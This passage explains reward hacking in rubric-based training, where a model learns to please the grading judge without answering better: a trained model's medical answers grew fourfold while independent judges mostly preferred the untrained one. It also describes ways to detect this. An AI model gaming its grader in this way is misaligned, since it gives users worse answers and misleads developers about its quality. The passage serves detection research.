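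Agents can also learn to score higher with the model that grades them without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a model with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies. On medical consultations, the trained model wrote four times as much as before. Two other judges compared its answers with the untrained model's without seeing the rubric. One preferred the untrained model in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all of them. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and in writing.

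*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to catch this during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family grades the same answers, and the researchers track the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge doesn't. If that share grows while the reward rises, the agent is probably learning to satisfy the training judge without meeting the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different developers and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree.

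A better judge won't help if the criteria are wrong. If the rubric gives a point for "consulted several sources", every judge will give that point to an agent that cites five copies of one press release. Developers also need tests that don't affect the reward, such as a collection altered in a way the agent hasn't seen in training.
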